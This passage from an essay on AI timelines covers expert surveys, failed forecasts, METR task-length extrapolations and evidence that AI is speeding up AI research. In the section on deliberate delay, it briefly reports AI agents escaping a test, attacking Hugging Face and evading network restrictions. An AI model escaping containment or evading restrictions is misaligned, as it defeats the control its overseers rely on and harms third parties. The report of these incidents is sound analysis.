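Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. In the table, AGI researchers are people working directly on artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
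|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. The cluster is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, but this doesn't show that they know more than the others. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* explains that a field can become too optimistic simply because of who joins it. Suppose a hundred students guess when human-level AI will arrive, and their guesses are right on average. If the twenty with the earliest guesses go into AGI research, the field will expect human-level AI too soon.

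For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65 entries. It also read the statements more cautiously than Armstrong had. For example, it took a prediction that AI will not exist by 2080 to mean only that AI is less likely than not until then, since the forecaster may hold the same view about 2100. On this reading, the median date at which forecasters thought AI more likely than not was 2037. Armstrong's method gives 2030 for the same entries, so the choice of interpretation shifts the median by seven years.

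AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the surveys, the dates were later than in the statements, seemingly by about a decade. People who volunteer a prediction often have something exciting to announce, and surveys also reach people who may never have planned to give a date. Most of the forecasters who put the Singularity between 2020 and 2040 volunteered their dates, so their forecasts are probably earlier than those of similar people who didn't volunteer one.

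### Do failed predictions discredit new ones?

By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, and their time horizons were about the same as those of the whole set. Armstrong and Sotala inferred from this that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference, because predictions with short horizons fail first. Suppose three people in 1990 predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and three more do the same in 2000. By 2012, three of the six predictions have failed: both of the ten-year ones and the twenty-year one from 1990. Ten-year predictions make up two-thirds of the failures but only one-third of the whole set, even though people chose the same horizons in both years. If the failures instead have the same mix of horizons as the whole set, the way people make predictions has probably changed.

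Forecasters writing before and after 2000 looked ahead by similar numbers of years, although all six predictions from before 1980 had unusually short timelines. This is some evidence that forecasters were not responding to developments in AI, since responding to them should have made their timelines shorter or longer.

But as AI Impacts noted, a reasonable forecaster can say for decades that human-level AI is the same number of years away. If she thinks it has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, provided it has not already arrived, the date by which she gives it even odds is always about 20 years ahead. She would have said 2010 in 1990 and 2030 in 2010 without changing her belief.

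### The Maes-Garreau law

People may also date the Singularity so that they will live to see it. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they are likely to die. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports this at third hand, from Kelly's account, and notes that nobody kept the data.

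Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put the arrival of AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Chance might produce nearly as many, since about 17 per cent would fall that close if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over sixty years.

AI Impacts tested the law by comparing predictions with the ages of the people who made them. If the law were true, a thirty-year-old would predict that AI is much further away than a sixty-year-old would, but the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. Misclassifying someone as an expert or non-expert does not affect either test.

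Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, but some people hope that uploading or the Singularity would. AI Impacts suggests that the Maes-Garreau law could still hold for predictions of those two. The evidence is weak, because Maes's data are gone and a small search by Kelly showed only that many people expected the Singularity within their lifetimes.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

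Because researchers choose whom to survey, the results depend less on who likes making predictions, but they still depend on who replies. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such a machine would exist.

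| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

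In the bottom row, which people often quote as the view of AI experts, 42 per cent of the replies came from the AGI conferences, the only group with a median of 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The average for the 50 per cent date was much later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few distant dates raised it a great deal. The table also leaves out people who ticked "never", as nearly 17 per cent did for the 90 per cent date. Counting their answers as very late dates would make that date later than 2075.

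Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and called it biased. To find out whether other non-respondents were equally sceptical, the researchers pressed 28 of them to answer. Three did, and the two in the group of most cited authors gave dates earlier than that group's median, but three replies are too few to show whether non-respondents in general were sceptical.

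Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". Three years later, 21 participants at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2045 for AI capable of research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

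Müller and Bostrom also asked how long superintelligence would take after human-level AI. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty, so a typical respondent expected a soft takeoff. The median chance within thirty years was 90 per cent in the AGI group, the people most committed to building human-level AI, and 50 per cent among the most cited authors.

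They also asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI, and the answers can already be partly checked. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48 per cent, followed by artificial neural networks with 40 per cent, faster hardware with 37 per cent and large datasets with 36 per cent. Developers built today's leading AI models by combining the last three. None of the three got a majority, even though AlexNet had appeared in 2012. Human-level AI may yet need something from cognitive science, but the survey is poor evidence that experts could see which methods would soon succeed.

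### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which questioned authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts says high-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and still fall well short of this standard.

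The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report. The fourth edition appeared only in September 2026, although AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the even-odds date from each edition:

| Year of survey | Even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence | Years ahead |
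|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In eight years, the expected wait fell by 27 years, and nearly half of that fall came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These figures measure researchers' opinions and changed unevenly, so extending the trend to a wait of zero around 2030 would not be a reliable forecast.

For the 2024 edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. It thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

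Low response rates are a smaller problem than they seem. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace explains that the survey pays respondents and keeps its invitation vague about the topic, which attracts people with no particular interest in it. In 2023, 15 per cent of those invited took part, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

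### Two questions, sixty-nine years apart

AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, which it calls full automation of labour. In 2023 the even-odds date for this was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for full automation of labour should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence.

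Different participants answered the two questions, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, which means the two groups should have held much the same views. With thousands of respondents, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes one explanation for the gap, which is that full automation requires businesses to deploy capable machines, not just the machines to exist. That could explain a delay, but the survey asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The wording may lead people to think of different examples. "Every task" might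 remind a researcher of the tests that AI systems keep passing, while "all occupations" might suggest surgeons, plumbers and primary-school teachers.

Whatever the cause, the gap shows that most respondents had no date in mind until they were asked, and that the wording of the question shifted their answers by more than half a century. Quoting either 2047 or 2116 alone as what AI researchers expect is therefore misleading, though headlines usually do this. *2022 AI expert survey results* acknowledges that its date of 2059 leaves out the answers about labour, and describes the omission as biased.

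The 2024 edition still had a gap of 56 years, with 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation, but both dates had moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for full automation fell from 2164 to 2116, and the date for high-level machine intelligence fell by about 12 years. If the wording distorts the answers by a similar amount each time, the change between editions is more informative than any single date. Researchers clearly came to expect human-level AI sooner, although their answers don't establish when they expect it.

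The headline date also depends on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to fit a complete curve to each respondent's three points and then combine the curves. Suppose three respondents give human-level AI a 90, 20 and 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. One analyst could report the mean, 40 per cent, and another the median, 20 per cent.

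In the *FAQ*, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates. She thinks they are useful mainly because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future anyway.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

The early forecasts that can be scored did badly. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and later human-level AI in 1993, with a ten-year margin. Neither forecast came true, and Voss's deadline of 2017 also passed unmet. The oldest survey was wrong too. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. The median answer was in fifty years, or about 2022, though the form seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years.

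Vinge's forecast is harder to score because he gave both a deadline and a range. His thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without greater-than-human intelligence, which a strict judge would count as a failure. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but his range runs to 2030, so that part is still open.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored more fairly, but scoring them takes longer. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2022. It did not arrive, but the respondent had given a 90 per cent chance that it wouldn't, so the result is little evidence for or against the forecast. Legg's most likely year, 2025, has also passed, but if he gave that year a probability of, say, 6 per cent, he thought there was a 94 per cent chance that it was the wrong year. Even Good's failure is ambiguous, because his phrase "more probable than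 not" could mean 95 per cent or only 51, in which case he was about as wrong as someone who loses a bet on a coin toss.

### Errors in the other direction

Recent forecasts of shorter-term progress have often been too cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), asked its panel to forecast the METR task length. This is the length of the longest software tasks that AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the starting figure as 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, which means doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, only 18 days after the survey opened,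 METR added a preview of a new Anthropic model, Mythos, to its results.

In another report that year, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so its results are firmer evidence than opinions about human-level AI. But a forecaster could underestimate next year's scores and still expect human-level AI too soon, if high scores on tests don't reliably predict whether AI can do a whole job.

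In the institute's earlier tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has tested their accuracy on forecasts half a century ahead.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it judged that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. If everything continued at that pace, superintelligence would arrive in about April 2029, 48 months after publication instead of 32. The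 forecast would then be off by 16 months, a far smaller error than Good's.

However, the grading covers only the early part of the scenario. Most of the acceleration comes later, once AI systems do the research, and the 2025 measurements can't show whether that will happen. The group's dates have also continued to move. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title begins "Q3.5 Timelines Update" and includes the claim that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "After All".

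Forecasts with short deadlines provide the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. In 2025 the AI Digest asked people to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened, and describes the survey as a way to track whether the world is following something like *AI 2027*. After several such rounds, readers will know whose predictions about benchmarks and revenue to trust, but nobody will have had practice at inferring the date of superintelligence from those measurements.

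### What past failures imply

Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed must have failed. The record would contain only failures whether human-level AI were a year away or impossible. Sixty years of failed predictions therefore rule out the early dates, but they don't prove that new predictions will fail.

Suppose that in 1965 a forecaster gave human-level AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving in the next hundred years, spread evenly over them, and a 20 per cent chance of arriving later or never. By the end of 2025, sixty of those years have passed without it. The possibilities that remain had a combined probability of 52 per cent in her original forecast, made up of 32 per cent for the next forty years and 20 per cent for later or never. Her chance of arrival by 2065 is therefore 32/52, or about 62 per cent, down from 80. But her chance of arrival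 between 2026 and 2040 has risen from 12 per cent to about 23 per cent, because the probability she gave to the first sixty years is now shared among the remaining possibilities.

The result depends on her starting beliefs. If she had been almost sure that human-level AI would come either by 2000 or not for centuries, the same sixty years would have made her give up on 2040. The failures therefore count most against forecasts that still use the same reasoning. Moravec's and Bostrom's hardware dates passed without human-level AI, which is evidence against assuming again that the software will follow within ten years. It counts much less against a forecast based on measured performance, though that kind of forecast has other weaknesses.

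Past errors are also a reason to widen a forecast in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala recommended much more uncertainty about any date for AI, and their advice holds despite the mistake in their spreadsheet. In 2012 the obvious way to apply it was to allow for later dates, because every forecast known to have failed had given too early a date. A researcher who answered 2059 in 2022 would have needed to allow for earlier dates, because the median answer moved to 2047 14 months later.

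## Why do forecasters now disagree about whether it will come before 2040?

As of November 2026, forecasters' dates for human-level AI, or for something beyond it, range from 2027 to about 2050. Some of them are predicting different kinds of AI, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. But they also disagree about facts, especially since METR reported early that month that AI was already speeding up AI research.

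### The current forecasts

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. This means, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than the rest of the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

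In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

AI companies have also named dates. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction precise enough to check and judges it unlikely to come true. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it claims "strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and a company may aim for a date that it has only a modest chance of meeting.

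In late July 2026, the median forecasts on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI must pass a short list of tests. A general AI system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, so a machine that could do all of OpenAI's research but had no skill with robots would not count.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest dates for AGI. In April and May 2026 its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so a typical expert gave AGI only about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The definition is also demanding, because the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

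| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target |
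| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 (median) | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 (median) | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, by a demanding definition | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians) | Arrival before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts, but not the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel. The AI Futures Project expects a machine that beats the top experts at virtually everything decades before the panel expects one that beats a 90th-percentile professional, even though the first machine would also meet the panel's standard. The panel answered about six months before METR's report and might give earlier dates now, though probably not twenty years earlier.

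The best-known sceptics mostly don't give dates. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, human-level AI could arrive before 2040 by another route. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI, which is a claim about the present. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, which would rule out the earliest forecasts but not necessarily forecasts of 2035.

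The record of recent short-term forecasts gives some reason to expect earlier dates than the panel's. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's target, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and late 2030, but nobody knows whether the ratio holds for longer-term forecasts.

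### From a 16-hour task to a working year

Many forecasts of an early date started from the METR task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the METR task length is the length at which a model's chance of success is 50 per cent. METR calls this a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the prediction horizon.

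The time a task takes people turned out to be a good guide to whether a model could do it. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, and rarely at tasks that take more than about four hours. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates from METR's newer figures that this length was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling in a little under four months.

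To get a date, a forecaster extends the trend until AI can do a job as long as a working year:

1. In spring 2026, METR estimated the task length of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours.
2. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long.
3. Seven doublings multiply a length by 128.
4. At four months each, seven doublings take 28 months and end in mid-2028. At seven months each, they take 49 months and end in spring 2030.

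METR described the 16 hours as a lower bound, and its interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the starting point is uncertain too.

| Task length in spring 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes four months | Date if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
| 16 hours | 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | Around the end of 2027 | Spring 2029 |

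All six dates fall well before 2040. They would still fall before 2040 if the starting length were wrong by a factor of a thousand, because that adds only ten doublings, or less than six years even at the slower pace. An extrapolated date can therefore fall after 2040 only if the trend slows considerably or if a year-long task is the wrong threshold.

Task length has so far grown faster than cautious forecasters expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 within weeks of her guess, and she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had very few long tasks, and for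 many of those it had guessed how long people would need.

METR published a new version in November, and its title refers to the difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

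The dates are also early because they rely on a 50 per cent success rate, and few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of all assignments. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of task Mythos Preview can complete falls to about four hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). A working year is then nine doublings away, which moves the dates to spring 2029 and mid-2031.

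It's harder to say what a 2,000-hour task length would mean. A machine that could succeed at half of year-long programming tasks would be extremely valuable, but it wouldn't have to be more intelligent than a good programmer, and it might not know which programs are worth writing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

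Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get shorter. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 21 months instead of 28. As with the earlier hyperbolic curves, the length would then become infinite, in this case after 40 months, in the summer of 2029. That could only mean that length no longer limited what the machine could do. The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

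### Does the speed-up compound?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks that a small team spent at the company studying internal data and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

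The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR itself warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Outsiders also can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Naam reports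 that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

If METR is right, AI must speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Better chips and bigger budgets were already producing part of the progress, and that part has not accelerated. Better methods must therefore be arriving two to three times as fast.
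2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so the researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so simply maintaining the new pace requires more and more help. Today's figure may be about ten.

In Crox's data, raw computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, which gives a similar result for the first step. If computing power kept growing as before, efficiency would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate, slightly more than Cotra assumed. The second step is less certain. Researchers would need an even larger speed-up if experiments matter more than their work, and a smaller one if experiments matter less.

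Cotra pointed out that Anthropic's staff had estimated a twelvefold speed-up in informal polls. This estimate agrees with her figure but supports it only weakly, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Cotra concluded that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Such an extrapolation is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated speed-up. Lifland and colleagues used figures of 1.2 for the speed-up due to AI in May 2026 and 1.7 for November. The gain over normal speed therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a factor of 3.5. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be almost ten times as fast as normal by November 2027. But if the figure for May had been 1.4, the same method would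 give only about three times as fast. METR's estimate for the autumn alone is uncertain by more than that difference of 0.2, so one can hardly tell from the extrapolation whether to expect an explosion or a useful boost.

The AI Futures Project's model gave at most a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. When the group kept only the simulated histories that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Because these histories were very unlikely under the model, the result may mostly reflect a flaw in it, and the group admits that it hasn't determined what is wrong. Its simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further speed-up from AI, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The 2027 forecast therefore doesn't require AI to keep speeding up progress, though getting from there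 to superintelligence probably does.

### Do test results carry over to real work?

METR's task length and Anthropic's index both rely mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is also the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when success is easy to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way in other kinds of work.

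METR also tested models' judgement in its November update. It asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so these failures count against the claim that an AI will soon replace every researcher at a company. They count less against the claim that AI makes existing researchers much faster, because the people can supply the judgement.

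Company records give more direct evidence about ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

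Naam used such records to argue that the famous charts are badly wrong. He estimated that AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam inferred task lengths from a general index of AI ability, so his figures are not direct measurements either.

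A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If it stayed constant, it would delay an extrapolated date by 20 months if each doubling takes four months, or by about three years if each takes seven. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because task length inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasters expected.

OpenAI's figures look less discouraging at lower success rates. In October its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35 per cent) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23 per cent). The length of task they could complete at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Reliability on short tasks may be improving slowly while agents begin to complete some long ones, and a company that can check results and discard the failures benefits from both.

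Part of the gap also comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the difference were tenfold, only about a threefold gap would remain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly estimated that AI's task length is two or three times shorter on random work inside AI companies than on METR's tests, but around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. The same model can therefore have a task length of a few hours on some work and several weeks on other work.

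In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its own capabilities index. A forecaster who thinks more of the same training will fix the remaining weaknesses can still expect human-level AI soon, while one who thinks fixing them requires a new method has little reason to rely on the trend in test scores.

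### Shortages and deliberate delay

A trend may slow down when its causes run out, even if it measures the right thing. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the task length will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning takes a large share of developers' computing budgets. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total spending by only 9 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent of the budget, but makes the total five and a half times as large if it starts at half. The post still suggests a median of about three years to AGI, so even a forecaster who expects a slowdown may expect AGI well before 2040.

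METR saw no major shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, which had changed several times during the investigation. A year without shortages is also weak evidence about the next ten years.

Developers can also choose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. In September it paused further training of its most capable models after another agent evaded network restrictions, and it later reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

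These pauses are evidence against Vinge's claim that competition makes progress impossible to hold back. A leading company stopped work while its rivals continued, and no law forced it to. But the pauses were short, and by November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses also followed incidents that threatened the company's own reputation and security. Vinge's argument was about whether rivals would give up an advantage for good, which is a much bigger sacrifice than stopping for a few weeks to repair a dangerous system.

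In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. His request doesn't yet show that companies will slow down together. METR investigated the same months and found that Anthropic's own models were improving at about twice their former pace.

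A two-year delay would matter a great deal to someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but it would not decide whether the Singularity comes before 2040. Pushing the 2027 date past 2040 would take a delay of more than 12 years, which would probably require an international agreement that several governments enforce. But for a forecaster whose central date is 2038, two extra years would be enough to miss the window.

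Deliberate delay also makes forecasts harder to score. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their forecast for 2027 applies only if neither happens. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on the "reasonable chance" of being within six months of an AI disaster or the overthrow of the government. It notes that even people who worry about such risks mostly expect them to be a few years away. If warnings like these lead to a pause and the predicted system does not appear in 2027, it will be difficult to tell whether the pause worked or the forecast was wrong.

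### Has it already begun?

Some people in the industry think the singularity has already started. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." According to the blog post *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

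Vinge defined the Singularity as beginning when greater-than-human intelligence exists. Today's models are superhuman at some tasks, as chess programs have been since the 1990s, but their work still falls short of an ordinary employer's standard, so they are not yet greater-than-human minds in his sense. Takeoff in the usual sense has not started either, because it begins only once human-level AI exists.

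Altman's claim is more plausible as a description of the feedback loop. He called AI's contribution to research in 2025 a "larval" version of recursive self-improvement and conceded that AI systems were not yet rewriting their own code independently. METR's report supports him on this point, though people still direct the research. Good's intelligence explosion also requires a machine to design its successor and the process to keep going. A loop with *p* = 0.5 in the earlier equation looks much like one with *p* = 1.5 in its first years, so a loop that has begun may never become an explosion.

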